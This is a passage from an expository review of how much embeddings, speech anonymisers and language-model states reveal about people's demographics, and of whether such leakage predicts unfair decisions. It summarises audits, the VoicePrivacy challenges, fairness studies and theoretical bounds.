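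How much this inflates the result depends on how often the labels are wrong and on which tweets. Suppose the labels matched the tweet authors' own descriptions of their race 80% of the time. An adversary that predicts the label with 84.7% accuracy, as one did from DeepMoji's vectors, would be right about race itself only 71% of the time if its errors were unrelated to the errors in the labels. Depending on how the errors overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. A small sample of tweet authors who had stated their own race would narrow this range.

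Synthetic data can cause a similar problem. *What are They Thinking?* used one language model to write all its examples from the same prompt, and it warns that accuracy on test examples from that source may not reflect performance on truly unseen data.

### Test sets that are too easy

Researchers often test for gender with pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she". Probes can score much higher on these pairs than on ordinary text. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) report that a linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on such pairs. The same kind of probe on the same model had an AUC of 0.70 on a realistic corpus, where about seven in ten sentences mentioned no demographic attribute.

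A short calculation explains most of the drop. The AUC measures how often the probe correctly ranks a pair of sentences, one from each group. If 70% of sentences carry no clue, both sentences lack one in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and the probe ranks those pairs at chance. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUC is 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. Hai and Li derive the general formula for this limit, which also applies to nonlinear probes. A perfect score on marked sentences therefore shows that the encoder preserves the word "he", but it is weak evidence of how many people the vectors expose.

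Conversations with chatbots show a similar contrast. Earlier studies, mostly using conversations from templates or language models, had found that models could infer users' demographics accurately. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict users' self-reported demographics from two models' internal states during real conversations. The probes beat the baselines in some later layers for almost every attribute. But the best macro F1 scores, which average performance over the groups, were only about 70 out of 100, even with two groups of equal size.

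Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that conversation topics are partial proxies for demographic groups, so a probe might beat the baseline by recognising the topic. That would be a real leak if people choose the same topics in ordinary use, but an artefact if their choices came from the study's instructions, which told many participants to discuss their values or something controversial.

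## What has the test found in encoders already in use?

Smart speakers and wearables listen for sounds such as alarms, breaking glass and coughing. An encoder turns each stretch of sound into a vector, which the device can send to the cloud instead of the recording. In November 2026 Chhaglani audited four widely used sound encoders to find out what their vectors reveal about anyone talking nearby. The encoders had learned to represent sounds in general, with no training to hide voices.

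The adversary was a logistic regression. For speaker identification, Chhaglani trained it on one two-second clip from each of the five people in the data and scored it on five other clips from each. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over ten random choices of clips, next to the gender scores.

| Encoder | Numbers in the vector | Speaker (guessing: 20%) | Gender (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
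| CLAP | 512 | 72% | 100% |
| PANNs | 2,048 | 52% | 83% |
| AST | 768 | 51% | 88% |
| YAMNet | 1,024 | 43% | 73% |

CLAP has the shortest vectors and leaks the most, so a vector's length is a poor guide to its privacy. Without running an attack, Chhaglani also measured how strongly each encoder's vectors depend on those of a speaker-recognition model. CLAP again ranked highest and YAMNet lowest.

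The gender scores have the weakness described earlier, because the same five people appear in the training and test data. This overlap isn't a problem for identification, where the attack is to recognise people already heard. But the clips come from Common Voice, a public collection that volunteers record on their own devices, so the adversary may have recognised a microphone or a room as well as a voice. Those cues would not help it tell apart people who share one smart speaker. Five is a realistic household size, but one group of five is weak evidence of how well the attack would work in other homes.

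### Text vectors

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tested whether an attacker can identify who wrote a sentence from its vector. The attacker has 10 to 50 sentences by each of 100 to 800 authors, runs them through the encoder and trains a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. Song and Raghunathan kept the number of labelled sentences small because an encoder helps an attacker most when labels are scarce. Someone with plenty of labelled text can train a good classifier on the text itself.

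The baseline was a neural network trained on the raw text of the same few sentences. The score was the percentage of new sentences whose true author was among the classifier's five most likely candidates. Random guessing among 100 authors would score 5%. Two existing encoders, Skip-thought and InferSent, beat the baseline, but their lead shrank as the number of labelled sentences grew. Encoders that the researchers trained themselves with a common method did best. Song and Raghunathan report an improvement of 1.5 to 3 times over earlier authorship methods and other kinds of encoder.

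They trace the leak to the training method, which gives neighbouring sentences similar vectors. Neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, so training also tends to give an author's sentences similar vectors, even though the encoder never receives the author's name. The sentences came from books, and an author's labelled and unlabelled sentences could come from the same book. Recurring characters and places may therefore have made the task easier than identifying the author of unrelated messages.

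Some newer language models keep a "recurrent state", a large, fixed-size array of numbers that changes with every word and carries information from earlier in a conversation. A service might store this state. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed comments by 300 synthetic authors into Qwen3.5-2B and sampled 8,192 numbers from its state, less than 0.2% of the total. They split the synthetic authors into five groups, trained adversaries on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested.

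The age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the training authors' median age. They were within five years of the true age for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the median guess. Adversaries also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common group. However, the authors are fictional, and a language model wrote their comments to fit assigned profiles, so real people may show their age less consistently.

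In another experiment, Fu and colleagues gave the model a private fact with four possible values and then continued the conversation on public topics. After 24 turns, an adversary trained on states from before those turns still identified the fact 42.2% of the time. When the researchers replaced the fact in matched conversations, the same adversary predicted the original value 21.1% of the time. Deleting the private message therefore doesn't remove the information if the service keeps the state.

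The hospital-note audit by Liu and colleagues used notes from real patients. It tested two vectors, and the more revealing one was the average over the whole prompt. Even before any censoring, an adversary could use that vector to predict recorded race with only about 32% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Instructing the model to be neutral about demographics made little difference.

A classifier that read the hospital's own clinician-written summaries predicted race with 29.8% accuracy, only slightly below the score for the averaged vector. The averaged vector may therefore reveal little more about race than an ordinary discharge summary does. It is still a leak if the hospital gives the vectors to people who aren't allowed to read the summaries, for example to run a search index or monitor the system.

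An attacker who can turn the vector back into text may not need to predict attributes. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, attacked commercial encoders with a model trained to reconstruct the input. From the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they exactly recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. They caution that these are not rates of attribute recovery. An instruction can concern health without revealing anything about the person who wrote it, and an imperfect reconstruction can still contain a diagnosis.

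### Voice anonymisation

The most developed testing practice is in voice anonymisation, which changes a recording so that it seems to come from someone else. The anonymiser takes the place of the encoder, and the tester trains a new adversary on the transformed speech it produces rather than on vectors.

Since 2020, the VoicePrivacy Challenge has invited teams to build anonymisers and has scored them all in the same way. The attacker holds an anonymised recording and some recordings of a known person, called enrolment recordings, and has to decide whether the speaker is the same. The attacker's model gives each such pair a similarity score and accepts it as a match if the score is above a threshold. A high threshold misses many true matches, and a low one accepts many false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where

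share of true matches missed = share of false matches accepted.

The equal error rate is 50% for guessing and 0% for perfect recognition, so a higher rate means better protection against that attacker. At the threshold where this rate is measured, the attacker's balanced accuracy is 100% minus the rate. The rate was 4.6% on the unprotected speech used in 2024.

*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) compares three attackers who know different amounts about the anonymiser.

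| Attacker | Enrolment recordings | Speech used to train the attacker's model | Equal error rate of the better anonymisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant: unaware of the anonymisation | Original | Original | Above 50% |
| Lazy-informed: has the anonymiser but does not retrain | Anonymised | Original | 33–43% |
| Semi-informed: has the anonymiser and retrains | Anonymised | Anonymised | 16–26% |

A developer who tested only against the ignorant attacker would have reported perfect privacy. An error rate well above 50% gives no more privacy than 50%, since an attacker who noticed could reverse every decision. The semi-informed attacker corresponds to the fresh adversary, and the 2022 and 2024 challenges used only this attacker.

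By 2024 the results looked much better. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that six of the 36 systems submitted reached an equal error rate of at least 40% against the semi-informed attacker. The system with the highest rate, 49.5%, transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the transcript, which removes nearly everything except the words. A model that recognises four emotions scored 71% on the original speech and 30.6% on this system's output, where guessing would score 25%.

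The organisers then tested whether the attacker was strong enough. It was a standard speaker-recognition network with fixed settings, and nobody had tuned it to particular anonymisers. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), outside teams built better attacks on seven of the anonymisers. The teams received about 104,000 training recordings from 921 speakers, in original and anonymised form, along with a description of every anonymiser and the code for three of the seven.

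Eleven teams submitted results. The best attacks lowered the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%. Four of the anonymisers had equal error rates of at least 40% against the standard attacker, which limited its balanced accuracy to 60%. Against the best attacks, all four fell below 30%, so balanced accuracy rose above 70%. The ranking of the anonymisers also changed, so the standard attacker had been unreliable even for comparing them. The organisers concluded that the earlier tests had overestimated the protection, though the best anonymisers still kept the equal error rate above 25%.

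The most successful team started from a network already trained to recognise speakers and adapted it to the anonymised speech. Their attack beat all others on six of the seven anonymisers. Like de-censoring, it uses what a model has learned from unprotected data. Other studies have found usable clues in the length and timing of speech sounds, which an anonymiser can leave intact while changing the voice. Any anonymiser that keeps the speaker's words also leaves them as a clue.

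One of the seven shows how an average can mislead. For each recording, it chooses at random between the synthetic reader (60% of the time) and a voice converter (40%). Its equal error rate against the standard attacker was 41.3%. On its own, the synthetic reader scores 49.5%, but converters of this type generally score no more than 10%. An attacker who could tell which method had produced a recording, and treated the two separately, would have an equal error rate of about

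0.6 × 49.5% + 0.4 × 10% ≈ 34%.

This attacker would learn almost nothing from most recordings but would usually be right about the others. A speaker who shared ten recordings could expect four of them to be weakly protected.

Protection can also differ between groups. For one anonymiser in the 2024 challenge, the equal error rate was 34% for women and 20% for men. The percentages are less precise than the number of comparisons suggests, because the 997 true matches in the test came from only 29 people. The recordings were all clean readings of English audiobooks, so the results may not apply to telephone calls or conversations.

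### What a real attacker needs

In an audit, the researcher supplies the adversary's training data, but a real attacker has to find it. According to Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, to train the adversary an attacker needs access to the vectors (for instance through a log or a storage system), the sensitive attribute of some of the same people, and a way to match the two, such as a customer number, a timestamp or the order of the rows. The attack matters only if it predicts the attribute better than the attacker could guess it without the vectors.

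Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, applied these conditions to VEIL, an anonymisation system introduced in the paper. VEIL keeps its encoder inside the organisation that owns the data and releases only vectors. An adversary with joined labels significantly beat the baseline on two of eight datasets, by 35 percentage points for handwritten digits and 40 for pictures of clothing. But the "sensitive" attributes in those two datasets were whether a digit was odd and whether a garment was for the upper body. Both follow from the labels the encoder was trained to preserve, so any useful vector would reveal them.

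The other six results are weak evidence of safety. On a dataset of applicants for consumer loans, the adversary's accuracy exactly equalled the baseline's, as happens when a classifier always gives the most common answer. It also matched the baseline against a comparison system with a different kind of protection. The adversary may have been unable to detect a leak in that dataset.

An attacker who can run the encoder can train a classifier without a join. They can collect texts or recordings by people whose attributes are known, encode them and train on the resulting vectors. Anyone could do this with DeepMoji or the four sound encoders, which are public. The reconstruction attacks surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) similarly all need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. VEIL's locked encoder therefore makes attacks harder, but an audit that gives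 the adversary labelled vectors does not measure how much harder.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method that weakens both requirements. It learns to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into the vector space of a known one, without matched pairs. The attacker then encodes descriptions of possible attributes, such as the names of diseases, and checks which ones lie closest to a person's translated vector, so no labelled examples of people are needed. The attack did about as well as a naive baseline when the two encoders were built on the same underlying model, and often much better when they were not.

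The audits differ in how many of these conditions an attacker could plausibly meet.

| Audit | Who could hold the vectors or recordings | Where the labels would come from | How the attacker would join them to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers, from sound vectors | The cloud service | One labelled clip per household member | Device or account number |
| Authors, from sentence vectors | Any service that receives the vectors | Public writing by each candidate | The prediction is itself a name |
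| Age, from a language model's state | Anyone who can read stored states | Comments by people of known age, run through the public model | Session or account number |
| Race, from hospital-note vectors | Search, monitoring or analytics systems | Race records for other patients | Patient or record number |
| VEIL | Anyone with access to logs or storage | Outside data about the same people | Any identifier left with the vectors |
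| Anonymised voices | Anyone who receives the recordings | Known recordings of each suspect | The prediction is itself a name |

The voice and authorship attacks meet the conditions best. Both use material an outsider could collect, and the VoicePrivacy tests define exactly what the attacker has. Their main assumption is that the attacker already has a list of candidates that includes the right person. The sound-event attack also suits a cloud service, if the service can get a labelled clip of each person in the home.

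The hospital-note audit is further from a practical attack. Its adversary trained on 20,000 examples with recorded race, and an insider who can link that many race records to vectors may be able to look up the rest. An outsider could train an adversary on notes from another hospital, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it would transfer. The language-model audit assumes that someone can read the stored state but not the conversation, which could happen if a service protects its caches less carefully than its messages.

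Removing names from the vectors may not prevent someone from joining them with other data. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) considers a database that encrypts its vectors and labels but gives each record a permanent number. Searches return similar records together, so an observer who sees only the numbers can sort the records into groups. If the observer also knows a few labels, or roughly how common each label is, they can then work out what the records in each group have in common.

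The bank would face this problem with its fifty numbers, because an outside firm has to say which applicant each prediction is for. Even if the bank gave every applicant a new random ID for each release, a firm that received two releases could match unchanged records by their vectors, provided the encoder always turns the same record into the same vector.

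## Does leakage predict unfair decisions?

An adversary that predicts race from hospital-note vectors proves that the vectors leak, but the hospital's own models may ignore race altogether. Three statements are easy to confuse:

- An adversary can predict the attribute from the representation.
- A decision uses the attribute, so removing it from the representation would change the decision.
- The decision treats the groups unequally.

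Suppose one number in the bank's vector shows with certainty whether an applicant would repay, and another shows the applicant's sex. As before, 300 of the 500 men and 200 of the 500 women would repay. An adversary predicts sex with 100% accuracy, however the lenders use the vectors.

| Lender | Uses the sex number? | Men approved | Women approved | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone who would repay | No | 300 | 200 | 20 points |
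| Approves everyone who would repay, plus 100 women who would default | Yes | 300 | 300 | 0 points |
| Approves only the men who would repay | Yes | 300 | 0 | 60 points |

One lender has a gap without using sex, and another uses sex to close the gap. The parity bound limits any gap to 2·BA\* − 1, but it is consistent with all three lenders because the limit is 100 points when the vectors reveal sex completely. Leakage therefore makes unfair decisions possible without causing them.

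Zero leakage forces the parity gap to zero, but it does not limit differences in error rates, which most of the studies below use to measure fairness. Many compare true positive rates. Among people who truly have a given label, the true positive rate is the share the model labels correctly.

### Eight training methods compared

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested the common assumption that hiding an attribute makes decisions fairer. They trained classifiers with eight methods, five times each, on two tasks. One was to label tweets as happy or sad, with the dialect-based race labels as the attribute. The other was to predict a person's profession, out of 28 options, from a short online biography, with gender as the attribute.

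To measure leakage, they trained a neural network to predict the attribute from each finished classifier's last hidden layer. To measure fairness, they took the difference between the groups' true positive rates for each label and subtracted the root mean square of these differences from 100, so a classifier with no differences scores 100.

| Method | What it does | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Professions: fairness | Professions: leakage |
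|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing about the attribute | 61.2 | 87.9% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
| Nullspace projection | Deletes linear information about the attribute | 85.6 | 86.7% | 88.6 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training | Trains against three adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8% | 90.6 | 88.6% |
| Gate | Gives the classifier the attribute outright | 90.1 | 100% | 90.4 | 100% |
| FairBatch | Changes how often training draws on each group | 90.6 | 88.4% | 89.5 | 98.0% |
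| EOGLB | Reweights examples to even out the groups' losses | 90.1 | 85.7% | 88.4 | 97.2% |
| Contrastive, overall | Mixes the groups' vectors together | 88.1 | 54.2% | 84.3 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, by label | Mixes the groups' vectors within each label | 84.1 | 80.1% | 85.2 | 84.9% |

In the training tweets, 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The test tweets were balanced. The model trained the ordinary way learned the link between dialect and mood, which explains its low fairness score.

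Gate leaks everything by design, yet its decisions on tweets were slightly fairer than those of the method that leaked least. Gate's training balances the data so that race no longer helps to predict mood, but the classifier can still use race in other ways. On the biographies, the method that leaked least also had the lowest fairness score, slightly below that of ordinary training.

Nullspace projection raised fairness on tweets by 24 points but lowered leakage by only 1.2. This is probably because the classifier's final layer takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it can use only linear information about race. The projection deletes that information, but a neural network can still find the rest.

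Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between how well a representation hid the attribute and how fair the decisions were. It was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies, where better hiding went with less fair decisions. To give five families of methods equal weight, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 points per family. The correlations are less precise than they look, because the resulting 100,000 points contain no more information than the 40 runs behind them, which come from only eight methods.

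The eight averages for the biographies give a correlation of −0.58, but eight unrelated pairs of numbers would produce one at least that strong about 13% of the time. These data therefore don't show whether the true relationship is negative or absent. The individual counterexamples are better evidence against the assumption, because one model that leaks everything and still makes fair decisions is enough to refute it.

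### Where leakage and bias move together

A producer who releases vectors cares more about the classifiers that users will train later than about one existing classifier. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied both kinds of classifier in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained RoBERTa, a text encoder, together with a final layer that predicts professions from biographies, and tried several ways of making the training data less biased. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new final layer on the original, biased data.

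They measured leakage by description length and reported it as compression, the factor by which the vectors shorten a message listing everyone's gender. More compression means gender is easier to extract. The bias columns below show the differences between men's and women's true positive rates, summed over all professions.

| Training data for the encoder | Compression | Bias, original final layer | Bias, new final layer |
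|---|---|---|---|
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| Larger gender group in each profession cut down | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Smaller gender group in each profession duplicated | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |

With the original final layers, the classifier trained on data with the larger groups cut down was the least biased, although its encoder leaked twice as much as the one trained without gendered words. Once each encoder had a new final layer, ranking the classifiers by bias gave the same order as ranking their encoders by leakage. Orgad and colleagues call the earlier improvement "superficial" because the final layer had learned to make fairer decisions while the encoder still held gender information.

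Another of their experiments kept leakage constant by leaving the released RoBERTa model unchanged and training only a final layer. Shrinking the larger groups lowered the bias from 3.09 to 1.62, though both classifiers used the same vectors.

Orgad and colleagues compared compression with CEAT, which tests whether career words lie closer to male names, and family words to female names, in a model's vectors. They did not compare compression with an adversary's accuracy. For professions, compression explained at most 35% of the variation in any of their bias measures before they replaced the final layer, and up to 57% afterwards. CEAT never explained more than 8%. The pattern was weaker with another encoder, DeBERTa, where compression explained at most 25%.

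The link looked much stronger in a second task, deciding which of two people "he" or "she" refers to. There, compression explained 78% to 84% of the variation in seven of ten bias measures. But the encoders fell into two clusters. Those trained with added gender-swapped copies of sentences had low compression and low bias, and the others were high on both. The strong fit therefore comes largely from a single change to the training data.

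Changing the representation directly gives better evidence of cause. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) altered the gender bias in a language model's input embeddings and found that bias in the model's later behaviour changed too.

### The dispute over medical images

Networks that detect disease in chest X-rays also learn to distinguish patients by race, sex and age. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, investigated whether this is associated with unequal error rates between groups. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from one hospital, varying the diagnosis, the attribute, the training method and its settings. They then froze the networks and trained logistic regressions to predict the attribute from their representations. To measure fairness, they compared how often each network missed disease in different groups of patients.

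Networks that leaked more information about the attribute tended to have larger gaps. The correlations ranged from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and the label "no finding". Yang and colleagues give figures for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, so it is unclear how general the link is. The correlations also don't show that leakage caused the gaps, because a training setting that increases a network's reliance on shortcuts could increase both.

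Leakage was still useful for choosing a network. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five outside datasets, in 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the network whose vectors leaked the least information about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Fairness at the original hospital did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere, and the correlation was negative in five of 16 combinations.

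These results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues. Shen's comparison includes methods designed to make decisions fairer without hiding anything, while Yang's networks share one architecture and many differ only in their training settings. Among similar models, high leakage may be a symptom of reliance on shortcuts. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests this idea by checking whether fairness changes with how strongly a model encodes the attribute.

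Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, object to treating a model's encoding of a protected characteristic as evidence that the model uses it. An earlier study froze a disease detector and successfully trained a replacement final layer to predict race. It concluded that such detectors risk relying on race. Glocker and colleagues reply that the original final layer determines what the detector uses, and the experiment discards that layer.

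For example, let a vector contain two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, with the same normal distribution. Suppose a patient has the disease when x₁ + x₂ is positive and belongs to one of two racial groups when x₁ − x₂ is positive. A new final layer can predict race perfectly by subtracting x₂ from x₁. The original layer adds the two numbers, and because their sum is independent of their difference, its diagnosis contains no information about race. Both layers need both numbers, so deleting one of them would not remove race from the vector.

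Glocker and colleagues call such a detector potentially safe. That description is reasonable for a hospital that keeps the final layer fixed, but the bank can't rely on it, because any firm that receives the vectors can learn to subtract.

They also show that unequal error rates can partly reflect who is in the test set. In one of their two collections, 16% of Black patients' scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 27% of white patients' scans, and Black patients were younger. When they resampled the test sets to even out such differences, some of the disparity in error rates disappeared.

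*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that encoding group membership is not in itself unfair. It can even help, if it stops a model from inheriting biases in the categories that doctors use. But the paper accepts that such models can discriminate, so it calls for thorough comparisons of how they perform in each group.

### Removing the attribute and watching the decision

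Researchers can test whether a model uses an attribute by removing it from the vectors and seeing what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with grammatical properties in BERT.

1. They trained linear probes to confirm that the vectors encode the property.
2. They removed it by nullspace projection.
3. They passed the edited vectors to BERT's original word-prediction layer, without retraining it, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

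Any damage to the vectors might hurt the predictions, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word accuracy, intact vectors | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
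| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's last layer relied heavily on parts of speech but not at all on phrase boundaries, even though a probe could easily find those boundaries. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removing each property.

The method has limits. Removing one detailed grammatical property took 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many random directions was nearly as destructive, so we can learn little about the property from this result. Removing a property can also remove information correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the property back as a separate input and retrained the last layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but not for the property that took 738 directions. The effect of removing a property can also depend on the task. When BERT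 had to guess a hidden word, removing information about where phrases end did reduce accuracy slightly more than removing random directions.

The bank could test one lender the same way, by removing sex from the vectors, keeping the lender's model fixed and counting how many decisions change. The result would apply only to that lender.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities on the same vectors. They used 230,697 X-rays, mostly from emergency and intensive-care patients at one hospital. For each of six pretrained encoders, they removed the linear information about each of 24 patient attributes in turn, trained a new classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded how far its AUC fell.

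| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict than sex or race but mattered far more, presumably because it causes changes visible on an X-ray that overlap with the findings. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the patient records explained about half of the variation in these falls. How well the vectors encoded the attribute explained only another 0.6%.

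Removing race also barely changed the differences between racial groups. The gap between the best-served and worst-served of four groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Removing two heart conditions correlated with race widened it to 0.079. Some of this gap is probably noise from the smaller groups, since the groups' AUCs were nearly equal when averaged over the findings.

Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, a small fall in performance shows only that a classifier can perform almost as well without the attribute. The original classifier may still have used it, which is why Elazar and colleagues did not retrain the prediction layer. Kim and colleagues' removal was also only linear, and a neural network could still predict sex from the edited vectors with an AUC of 0.97. Nonlinear removal of five of the attributes gave the same ranking, with sex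 and race again mattering least.

### Does hiding the attribute help?

If leakage and unfairness can come apart, censoring may cost accuracy without making decisions better for anyone. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a version of this for the case where test data come from the same distribution as training data. They call censoring "effective" if it removes sensitive information that an ordinary encoder would have kept, and "harmless" if it loses nothing that helps to predict the outcome. The two cannot both hold:

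1. Assume that an ordinary encoder keeps exactly the information that helps to predict the outcome.
2. If censoring is effective, the ordinary encoder kept some sensitive information, so that information helped in training.
3. The test data have the same distribution, so the information helps there too.
4. Removing it therefore makes predictions worse, and censoring is not harmless.

The argument depends on the assumption in its first step, which real encoders often violate. For example, Song and Shmatikov's encoders learned attributes that were barely correlated with their tasks. Censoring could remove such unneeded information without reducing accuracy, and it would still protect privacy.

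The experiments nevertheless agree with the theorem. Jones and colleagues trained 660 networks on X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. When the training and test data came from the same source, adversarial censoring left accuracy about the same or reduced it, in both groups and for all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute.

They then added bias to the training data for one group and tested on unbiased data. Censoring improved that group's accuracy only when the bias had altered the images themselves and the attribute was easy to predict from them. It helped little when the bias came from dropping patients or mislabelling them. When the attribute was hard to predict, censoring substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the network could not separate the attribute from the signs of disease.

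This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that adversarial training gave the smallest average gaps on outside data. But they measured the difference between groups, which shrinks if the model gets worse for the better-served group, while Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy. A hospital needs both figures to tell whether anyone has benefited.

Censoring can also make decisions less equal on tasks the producer did not anticipate. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that in most papers, the representation is evaluated on the same task used to train the encoder. An encoder could do well on such a test by outputting only its yes-or-no prediction for that task, which would be useless for other tasks.

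They therefore trained encoders for one task and tested the vectors on four others. On hospital records, the encoders learned to predict whether a patient had serious long-term illnesses while hiding whether the patient was over 60. Other users then trained small neural networks on the vectors to predict other health indicators. When these indicators were only weakly related to the original task, some of the supposedly fair vectors led to larger demographic parity gaps than an ordinary classifier trained on the raw records.

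This case shows particularly clearly that unfairness can increase when leakage does not. Vectors computed from a record alone cannot contain more information about age than the record does, so the largest possible gap cannot have grown, but the actual gap did. The encoder had probably discarded whatever was useful for the new task, so the new classifier relied on the remaining signs of illness, which are correlated with age.

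Pouget and colleagues also trained encoders to preserve the whole record instead of the answer to one task. For one method, FARE, this clearly improved results on weakly related tasks but worsened them on closely related ones. A producer who doesn't know what users will predict therefore has to test several unrelated tasks and report, alongside the adversary's score, the gaps that ordinary classifiers produce on each task.

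## Can the test be turned into a guarantee?

Users can always try adversaries and tasks that the producer didn't test. A guarantee about all of them requires a certificate, which is an upper bound, holding with stated confidence, on what any adversary can predict and how unequal any downstream classifier can be. An upper bound on the optimal adversary's balanced accuracy would cover both, but it is hard to get one from data on a finite number of people.

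### Why samples alone are not enough

Suppose the bank has a different vector for each of 10,000 applicants, and no adversary has predicted sex from them better than by guessing. The vectors may be independent of sex. Or they may all come from a fixed list of a trillion vectors, each assigned by coin toss either to men only or to women only. Anyone who has the list with its assignments can then look up every applicant's sex.

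The bank can't tell these two cases apart. Its 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares a vector from the list is about 1 in 20,000. Without a repeat, the second kind of data looks exactly like the first. The optimal adversary scores 100% in the second case, so any method for calculating an upper bound that is right 95% of the time whatever the data must return 100% at least 95% of the time there. It must then return 100% about as often in the first case, where the optimal adversary scores 50%.

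*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) shows that, for continuous vectors, any upper confidence bound on the total variation distance that assumes nothing about the distributions is trivial, although lower bounds can be informative. The paper proposes bounding a "blurred" version of the distance instead, for which both kinds of bound can be informative. A bound on the blurred distance doesn't protect the bank if users receive the original vectors, because an adversary can use them without blurring.

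*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning. If every possible relationship between vectors and attribute counts equally, every learning rule, including random guessing, has the same average error on vectors outside its training data. So no method is guaranteed to estimate the optimal adversary's error to a given precision, for every encoder, from a given number of examples.

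Their simulations show how much depends on the encoder. In one system, nearby outputs usually came from the same secret. An adversary that copied the label of the nearest training example needed 333 examples to come close to the optimal error, while one that counted labels separately for each exact output needed 35,016. In a second system, with 10,000 possible outputs, neighbouring outputs always belonged to different secrets. There the nearest-neighbour adversary needed 29,863 examples and the counting adversary 22,908. With 10,000 examples, the nearest-neighbour adversary would still be wrong about 32% of the time on this system, although the optimal adversary is never wrong. (The paper's own formula counts some cases twice and gives 47%.)

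### What the nearest neighbour reveals

Some adversaries approach the optimum as the amount of data grows without limit. The nearest-neighbour rule may never reach the optimum, but it still gives a bound on it. *Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) used this bound to evaluate defences against website fingerprinting, an attack that uses the pattern of someone's encrypted traffic to guess which page they are visiting.

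The reasoning is short. Let *r* be the probability that the optimal adversary is wrong about a person with a given vector. With enough data, that person's nearest neighbour has almost the same vector, so their sexes are like two independent draws with the same odds. The draws differ with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). Averaging over all vectors gives

R_NN ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*),

where R_NN is the nearest-neighbour adversary's error and R\* is the optimal adversary's. With equal numbers of men and women, this can be rewritten as a limit on the parity gap:

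largest gap ≤ √(2A − 1),

where A is the nearest-neighbour adversary's accuracy. In the three-value example, an adversary that copies the sex of a random applicant with the same value is right 58.3% of the time. The formula then gives a maximum gap of 0.41, very close to the true 0.40. It also shows how much room a low score leaves, since an accuracy of 51% still allows a gap of 14 points.

The inequality holds only in the limit of infinitely many applicants. In fifty dimensions, an applicant's nearest neighbor among 10,000 others may be far away. For the earlier example's encoder, which stores sex in a late decimal place, the formula would put the maximum gap near zero, although the true maximum is 100 points.

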